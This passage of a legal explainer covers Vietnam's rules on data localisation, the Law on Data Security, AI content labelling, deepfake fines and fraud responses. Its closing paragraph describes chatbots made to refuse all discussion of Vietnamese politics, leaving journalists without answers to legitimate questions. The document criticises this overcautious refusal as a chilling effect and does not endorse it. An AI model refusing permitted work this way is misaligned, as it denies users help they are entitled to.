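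The percentage fines also apply only if the firm transferred data without an assessment, hid or misdeclared its data flows, or continued after an order to stop. The decree sets a separate fine of VND 50 million to 100 million for missing consent, contracts or security measures. DFDL's *Vietnam: New Data Sanctions Regime Has Real Teeth* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead links the percentage fines to those failures, a reading the decree's text doesn't support. If the firm had filed an accurate assessment and only forgotten the contract, its maximum fine for the transfer would be VND 100 million, an eightieth of the lowest percentage fine.

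The firm could still dispute causation. Article 56 refers to acts "leading to" disclosure or loss, and a hacker might have caused the leak even if the firm had completed its paperwork. Officials could reply that a proper assessment would have exposed the provider's weak security. This reply is stronger if the form would have required the firm to examine that weakness.

Officials can also suspend the firm's transfers for six to 12 months and make it surrender the proceeds. The firm must notify the data protection agency within 72 hours of discovering a leak that may harm its customers, or pay another VND 40 million to 60 million.

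### What must stay in Vietnam

Articles 19 and 20 of the Government of Vietnam's Decree 333, which took effect the day it was issued, contain the data localisation rules (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses*, 2026). The rules cover the personal information of people who use services in Vietnam and the account data those people create. The account data consists of account names, times of use, credit card details, email addresses, registered phone numbers and the latest login and logout IP addresses.

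Prompts and chat histories aren't in the list of account data. But people often describe themselves to a chatbot, so an AI company should assume that many of its logs contain users' personal information and have to stay in Vietnam. A company that doesn't collect one of the listed items, such as credit card details, apparently doesn't have to start. The company and the ministry's cybersecurity force agree on which of its existing data it will store.

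Domestic companies of any size must store this data in Vietnam. A foreign group's Vietnamese subsidiary probably counts as domestic. Companies can choose how to store the data as long as they can retrieve it promptly for the authorities.

A foreign company has to store data in Vietnam only if the Minister of Public Security orders it to. The rule applies to companies in listed fields, which include social networks, e-commerce, online payment, games, chat services and "online applications". The last of these would cover most consumer AI products. The minister issues the order if people use a company's service to break the cybersecurity law, the ministry's cybersecurity force asks the company in writing three times within six months to help, and the company fails to comply fully or obstructs the authorities. The order also requires the company to open a branch or representative office in Vietnam,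 and it has 12 months to do both.

Companies must store the data for at least 24 months from when they receive a request. This makes sense for foreign companies, but it's unclear how it applies to domestic ones, whose duty doesn't depend on a request. A domestic company should store the data from the start. Service providers must also keep system logs for at least 12 months, including login times, IP addresses and records of how they handled posted content.

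Article 38 of Decree 330 sets a narrower location rule for marketing. An organisation that emails product information from servers outside Vietnam faces a fine of VND 40 million to 60 million, so the mail server's location matters for a company whose AI agent writes and sends promotional emails.

### Two fines for failing to store data

Articles 29 and 33 of Decree 330 both punish a failure to store data in Vietnam:

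| | Article 29 | Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Users' personal information, relationships and the data they create | "National security-sensitive data" |
| Fine for an individual | VND 50–70 million | VND 30–50 million |
| Fine for an organisation | VND 100–140 million | VND 60–100 million |
| Further measures for this failure | Order to apply security measures | Order to store the data and open an office; ending the company's telecoms or internet services; expulsion of foreign offenders |

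DFDL give only the VND 30 million to 50 million figure for localisation, which is Article 33's rate for individuals.

Strangely, the fine is lower for data the decree treats as sensitive for national security. The localisation articles of Decree 333 don't use that phrase, so they don't help officials choose between Articles 29 and 33. Article 33 also punishes ignoring an order to store data, so it probably fits a foreign company that has defied the minister, while Article 29 fits a domestic company that never stored the data. On this reading, the foreign company faces a lower fine, but it can lose its internet service in Vietnam, and the authorities can also block it under Decree 327.

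Article 29 sets a separate penalty for foreign companies that have no local office, and it does not mention an order. A foreign company that has never received an order can reasonably argue that Decree 333 requires a local office only after the minister's decision.

### The Law on Data Security

The National Assembly passed the Law on Data Security on 20 November 2026, according to Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Kỳ họp thứ 2, Quốc hội khóa XVI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and classifies data by the harm that a security incident could cause. VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) describes five levels:

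| Level | Possible harm from an incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, or negligible harm to organisations' and individuals' rights and interests |
| 2 | Harm to those rights and interests, or disruption to an organisation's normal work |
| 3 | Serious harm to those rights and interests, or harm to public order, public interests or national security |
| 4 | Exceptionally serious harm to public order or public interests, or serious harm to national security |
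| 5 | Exceptionally serious harm to national security |

Level 5 data cannot leave the country unless the Prime Minister authorises it or another law allows it. For Levels 4 and 5, the data security authorities will lead a security assessment of the transfer file. The draft that the Assembly debated on 4 November exempted Levels 1 and 2 from the law's transfer procedures and let companies assess Level 3 transfers themselves (Viet Nam News, *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication*, 2026). Companies should check the final text before relying on either concession.

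The duties on AI developers and deployers begin at Level 3. This level can include medical conversations, because a leak could seriously harm the people in them even if it didn't affect national security. Companies handling data at this level or above must get their training data from lawful sources and protect its integrity. They must also prevent data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples to change how a model behaves, and guard against unauthorised reconstruction of the original data.

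The last duty partly fills a gap in the personal data rules, which don't specify who is responsible when a model reproduces its training data. The new law places the duty on both a system's developers and its deployers, but it is still unclear how they will share the blame for a particular leak.

AI systems that plan and decide for themselves must work within defined limits and keep security logs. People must be able to supervise them, intervene, suspend them and revoke their permissions in time. For a customer service agent that can issue refunds, a company might set a spending limit and let staff cut off the agent's access to the payment system. To meet the requirement, the cutoff would generally need to work before the agent finishes its task.

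If poisoning compromises a system and directly threatens national security, the authorities can order the company to correct it within 72 hours or impose emergency technical measures themselves. Finding the corrupted examples and retraining a large model may take much longer, so the developer will need an older, clean version to restore or a way to switch off the affected function. The law also bans using data, algorithms or AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order.

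### Security and cost

The state has a reasonable case for making foreign companies store data locally. Police investigating online fraud need user records quickly, and a company with no staff or servers in Vietnam can ignore their requests. Decree 333 requires local storage only from companies that have failed to cooperate after repeated requests, so a foreign service can avoid it by cooperating. That may be difficult if its home country's law forbids the disclosure, or if the company regards the request as political.

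The case for making every domestic company do the same is weaker. The police can already order a Vietnamese company to hand over its data, wherever the servers are. A local copy may get them the data faster, but it also gives attackers another target and costs money that a law-abiding foreign competitor doesn't have to spend. A start-up built on foreign cloud services could have to run two systems.

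Multinationals complain instead that Vietnam's approach is hard to fit into a global data strategy. Pham Duy Nghia of Ton Duc Thang University calls the approach a "limited model" in a 2026 paper on data localisation, but also examines this practical difficulty. Uncertainty adds to the difficulty. From July 2027, a company may have to classify one dataset as basic or sensitive, check it against the core and essential lists, and give it a security level from 1 to 5. The Government could reduce this work considerably by publishing a table of how the three systems correspond and examples of transfer assessments that passed.

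## Generated content, deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud

A business that publishes realistic AI-generated content in Vietnam generally has to label it, but labelled content can still be unlawful. The AI Law sets the labelling duties. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law determines what the content may show and how quickly a platform must remove unlawful content.

### Who has to label what

Article 11 of *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025), the AI Law, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, regardless of who built it. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional or commercial activities.

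Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images and video that the systems generate. Deployers must tell the public when generated or edited content, including text, could mislead people about whether a person or event is real. If audio, images or video imitate a real person or recreate a real event, the deployer must add an easily recognisable label.

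Suppose a cosmetics shop in Da Nang uses a foreign company's video generator to put a well-known singer's face in an advertisement. The foreign company has to embed the mark. The shop has to add the visible label and also needs the singer's permission. A teenager who makes the same video for friends isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-commercial use, but the Cybersecurity Law's ban on unlawful fakes still applies.

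The Government issued the implementing rules, Decree 142/2026, on 30 April 2026, and they took effect the next day. Providers can mark content with metadata or digital signatures, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Deployers must show the label before or when people see the content, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* (2026). The label can go on the content itself, in a caption, in the platform's interface or, for films, in the credits. No label is needed for technical touch-ups that leave the meaning and context unchanged, AI translations and summaries that keep the original meaning, or material that stays inside a company.

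When several companies work on one piece of content, those that create or edit it must pass on the information needed for the label, and the publisher must inform the public. The publisher's duty depends on the information it received, so if an advertising agency had made the shop's video and hidden the use of AI, the shop would have a reasonable defence. In a May 2026 letter, BSA (a software trade association) and other American business groups asked the Government for more flexible labelling rules or a clearer statement of who must comply.

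Under Decree 237/2026, in force since 1 July, news organisations must also label AI content that could mislead their audience, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026). They must check AI-assisted material and are responsible for its accuracy and legality, Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Từ 1/7, Cơ quan báo chí phải gắn nhãn nội dung* (2026) reported.

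Providers and deployers of AI systems already operating before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply with the AI Law, or until 1 September 2027 for systems in healthcare, education and finance. Newer systems have no grace period.

### What a missing label costs

The AI Law leaves the Government to set fines, and it is still unclear what a company would pay for omitting a label. Decree 401/2026 caps fines in the digital technology industry at VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree applies from 22 December 2026. Báo Văn Hóa's report on the decree, *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), lists AI violations among its topics.

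It is unclear whether Decree 401 punishes breaches of the AI Law. The National Assembly removed the AI chapter from the Law on the Digital Technology Industry when it passed the AI Law, so a decree about that industry could easily leave out labelling. Companies should check whether the decree contains a specific labelling offence before they quantify the risk.

### Which content is illegal

Articles 7 and 13 of the 2025 Cybersecurity Law contain long lists of banned content, and they apply whether a person or a machine produced it. They include:

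- propaganda against the state, including defaming the "people's administration" and insulting leaders or national heroes
- distorting history, denying revolutionary achievements or insulting religion
- false information that harms someone's reputation, confuses the public or disrupts economic activity
- false information about goods, banking or securities
- calls for a boycott that damage a company
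- false, inaccurate or incomplete maps of Vietnam

Several of these bans apply even when no one is deceived. A satirical video that insults a national leader may be illegal even if it is prominently labelled as AI-generated. A developer could violate the ban on maps by accident, because an image generator might leave out the islands Vietnam claims in the South China Sea even if no one asked it to.

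The AI Law's bans are narrower. It prohibits using simulated people or events to deceive or manipulate people intentionally and systematically, if this causes serious harm. It also prohibits falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Deleting or falsifying a mandatory label is also illegal. From July 2027, the Law on Data Security will add the ban on AI-driven information manipulation that VietNamNet described.

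### Who answers for a chatbot's reply

The content rules don't mention chatbots, so officials would have to apply provisions written for websites and social networks. They would have to do this, for example, if a user asked a retailer's chatbot about a local official and it falsely replied that the official took bribes.

A user who posts the chatbot's reply on social media is responsible for spreading it. Article 14 of Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who drafts, posts or disseminates banned information to remove it on request and bear legal responsibility. A user who only reads the reply has done none of these things, but one who deliberately prompts the chatbot to write the accusation has arguably drafted it.

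The retailer faces the most legal risk of the three. Article 14 also requires whoever manages an information system to prevent, detect and remove banned content on it, regardless of who wrote the content. The retailer could argue that it didn't know what the model would generate. That helps with the ban on spreading information "known to be false", but other bans in Article 13 have no explicit knowledge requirement. Its better argument may be that a reply to one customer isn't "posted or disseminated", though the law doesn't settle this.

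The model supplier's legal position depends on how it provides the model. The law defines an information system broadly enough to include hardware and software set up to create information. A company that runs the model on its own servers could therefore count as the manager of a system, even if the retailer's name is on the chatbot. A company that only publishes a model for others to download has a much stronger case that it is not a system manager, because it does not manage any system on which the reply appears.

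Compensation follows different rules. Under Article 29 of the AI Law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people the system harms even if everyone followed the rules, and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. The Government listed high-risk systems in Decision 33/2026, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). If the retailer's chatbot isn't on the list, the official would have to rely on ordinary civil law. The AI Law doesn't specify how the retailer and the model supplier would split the compensation in that case, so their contract should.

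### Verification, user data and removal

Platforms must verify accounts so that they know who posted content. Article 16 of the Cybersecurity Law requires a parent or guardian to register a child's account in the adult's name. Decree 330 sets a fine of VND 50 million to 100 million for companies that take no suitable measures to detect children opening accounts themselves. The rules on children's accounts matter for any chatbot popular with schoolchildren.

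The police can demand user data and can also order a company to remove content within 24 hours, or within six hours if the content threatens national security. Under Article 25, the company must act on a request from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity force, even without a court order.

| Failure | Article of Decree 330 | Fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No measures to prevent, detect or remove unlawful content | 12(1) | VND 20–40 million |
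| Still no such measures after an official request | 12(2)(a) | VND 40–60 million |
| Not authenticating a user who registers an account | 29(1)(a) | VND 60–100 million |
| Not removing content within 24 or six hours of a request | 29(2)(a) | VND 100–140 million |
| Withholding user data, or delaying it more than 24 hours, without a plausible reason | 30(1)(a) | VND 50–100 million |
| Not deleting unlawful or false information after a request | 32(1)(a) | VND 50–100 million |

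Several of these offences overlap, so a platform that ignores a removal request could fall under Article 12, 29 or 32, with maximum fines ranging from VND 60 million to 140 million. Article 29 seems the best fit for a late removal because it contains the deadlines. It also has the most serious consequences, since officials can order an end to the company's internet services in Vietnam or the removal of its app from stores serving the country.

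Under Decree 147, social networks must also remove illegal content within 24 hours of a request. They must temporarily lock accounts, pages and groups with five violations in 30 days or ten in 90 days. These rules apply to an AI company if its product lets users publish to each other, for example through a public feed of generated images.

Removing content is harder for a chatbot operator than for a social network. The operator can delete a shared conversation in minutes, but the model may produce the same statement for the next user. The operator therefore needs a filter that staff can update immediately and someone who can receive an official request at night.

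### Fines for deepfakes

The Cybersecurity Law's ban on faking people with AI covers only fakes made "contrary to the law regulations". This wording leaves room for lawful uses, such as dubbing an actor who has agreed to it. A separate provision on impersonation covers fakes that affect a person's reputation, honour or dignity. The amount of the fine depends on what the fake is for:

| Conduct | Article of Decree 330 | Individual | Organisation |
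|---|---|---|---|
| Creating, posting or sharing fake information that affects security and order | 9(2)(d) | VND 10–20 million | VND 20–40 million |
| Creating or spreading false or unverified information that affects others' rights and interests | 11(2)(a) | VND 10–20 million | VND 20–40 million |
| Unlawfully sending messages or making calls in the name of an agency or organisation | 14(4)(c) | VND 30–50 million | VND 60–100 million |
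| Using AI or deepfakes to forge a face or voice for unlawful account authentication | 34(2)(c) | VND 30–50 million | VND 60–100 million |

A fake video of a dam collapsing fits Article 9 because it could cause panic. The shop's unauthorised video of the singer fits Article 11 better, since it harms one person's interests and hardly affects security. Article 14 covers the names of agencies and organisations, so it would apply if the shop used a cloned voice to pose as a bank on the phone, but not if a caller imitated someone's daughter.

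Someone who spreads a fake on social media may pay a larger fine under Decree 174/2026 than under Article 9. Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026) reports a fine of VND 30 million to 50 million for false information that causes public panic. Decree 330 is meant to be tough on deepfakes, but because it takes priority for cybersecurity violations, someone who shares the dam video could pay less if officials treat it as a cybersecurity matter.

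In May 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Triệu Mạnh Tùng of the Ministry of Public Security said that the draft of Decree 330 would strictly penalise AI-generated fakes, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The newspaper gave no amounts, so its report doesn't show whether the Government later lowered the fines. Article 34 of the final decree names deepfakes and sets a fairly high fine, but Article 9 sets the same fine whether someone made the fake with AI or with ordinary editing software. The final decree kept the much higher penalties promised for misusing personal data.

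Tùng also described plans for a separate decree that would hold administrators of social media groups responsible for members' posts. Article 12 of Decree 330 already covers some of this, with a fine of VND 10 million to 20 million for a person who manages a group and takes no measures against unlawful content.

### When conduct becomes a crime

Fines under Decree 330 are for conduct that isn't serious enough for prosecution. If officials see signs of a crime, they must send the file to the criminal authorities, who can return it for a fine if they decide not to prosecute. Deepfaking someone's face can therefore bring a heavier penalty than a VND 50 million fine.

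Whether fraud is a crime depends mainly on the amount taken. Article 174 of the 2015 Penal Code sets the usual threshold at VND 2 million, less than US$100, but smaller sums can qualify in certain circumstances, such as when the offender has a previous conviction. A caller who obtains VND 20 million by cloning a relative's voice has therefore committed a crime rather than an administrative violation.

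Political content has no such threshold. Article 117 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to make, store or spread material intended to oppose the state. The normal sentence is five to 12 years in prison. Because making or storing the material is enough, a user could in principle commit this crime with a chatbot without posting the result. Prosecutors would have to show that the user intended to oppose the state, and a saved prompt might be their best evidence.

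### How the state responds to fraud

Much online fraud needs no AI. Criminals build fake shops, send messages in a bank's name and move the money through accounts rented from other people. AI mainly helps them make impersonations more convincing to victims and forge the face or voice that a bank uses to identify a customer.

Since July 2024 the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, has required banks to check a customer's face for online transfers above VND 10 million, and for smaller transfers once the customer's daily total passes VND 20 million. These checks make rented accounts less useful to fraudsters, because the registered owner has to be present for those transfers. They do little to protect a victim who believes that a cloned voice is her son's, because she passes the check herself and sends the money willingly.

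In 2025, police announced the arrest of 14 people suspected of laundering about VND 1 trillion and accused them of using AI-generated faces to pass bank verification. The sum is what the group allegedly laundered from crime in general, so it doesn't measure losses to deepfakes.

Việt Nam News reported that banks have been removing unreliable customer records and telephone companies have checked subscribers against the national population database. Under Article 34 of Decree 330, a company that runs financial accounts must suspend transactions or freeze an account when it discovers an error or leak, or when the cybersecurity force asks. Failing to do so carries a fine of VND 40 million to 60 million. The company must also warn account owners about transactions and keep device details, IP addresses and login times for at least 90 days.

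The largest fines in this area seem aimed at banks. An organisation that opens accounts improperly, or maintains financial accounts under fake identities, faces a fine of VND 140 million to 200 million. An individual who forges a face to open an account can be fined at most VND 50 million if prosecutors don't take the case. This makes some sense, since a bank can close thousands of false accounts, while police have to find each fraudster, many of whom may be abroad.

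Warnings are the main defence for people a fraudster has already persuaded. The Cybersecurity Law prioritises educating children, older people and those with cognitive difficulties, and requires online services to warn users of risks. A bank that delayed an unusual transfer and phoned the customer would probably help more than a general notice, because it would interrupt the deception in progress.

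### The dispute over free expression

Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, called on Vietnam in December 2024 to revise or repeal Decree 147 and other internet laws. It argued that police treat criticism of the Communist Party as a national security matter, so rules presented as protection become another way to suppress dissent. In February 2025, in a case that did not involve AI, a Hanoi court sentenced Huy Đức, one of the country's best-known independent journalists, to 30 months in prison over political posts on Facebook.

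The Government responds that the rules protect citizens and public order. The Cybersecurity Law lists a "healthy cyberspace" and the protection of people's rights among its aims, and requires cybersecurity work to respect human rights. Tùng defended the new penalties by pointing to the growing use of deepfakes to spread false news. The Government has a strong case when a fake impersonates a private person or helps to steal money, because the victim may suffer most of the harm in the first day and can't wait for a court.

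This reasoning doesn't justify the same speed for political content. A platform can usually check whether a video uses a woman's face without her consent. Deciding whether an article "distorts history" is a matter of judgement, yet the platform has to accept the police's view within 24 hours, or six if they call it urgent. Most companies will delete before questioning the request, because refusing risks removal from the app stores and the provisions on content removal set no penalty for deleting something lawful.

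Chatbot operators have even more reason to be cautious, because they can avoid the risk by making the model refuse to discuss Vietnamese politics. A journalist who uses the chatbot to summarise a court case or check a historical claim may then get no answer, even though no official has asked the operator to remove anything. The Government could reduce this effect by limiting the shortest deadlines to fraud, sexual images and threats to life, and letting an independent body review other requests.
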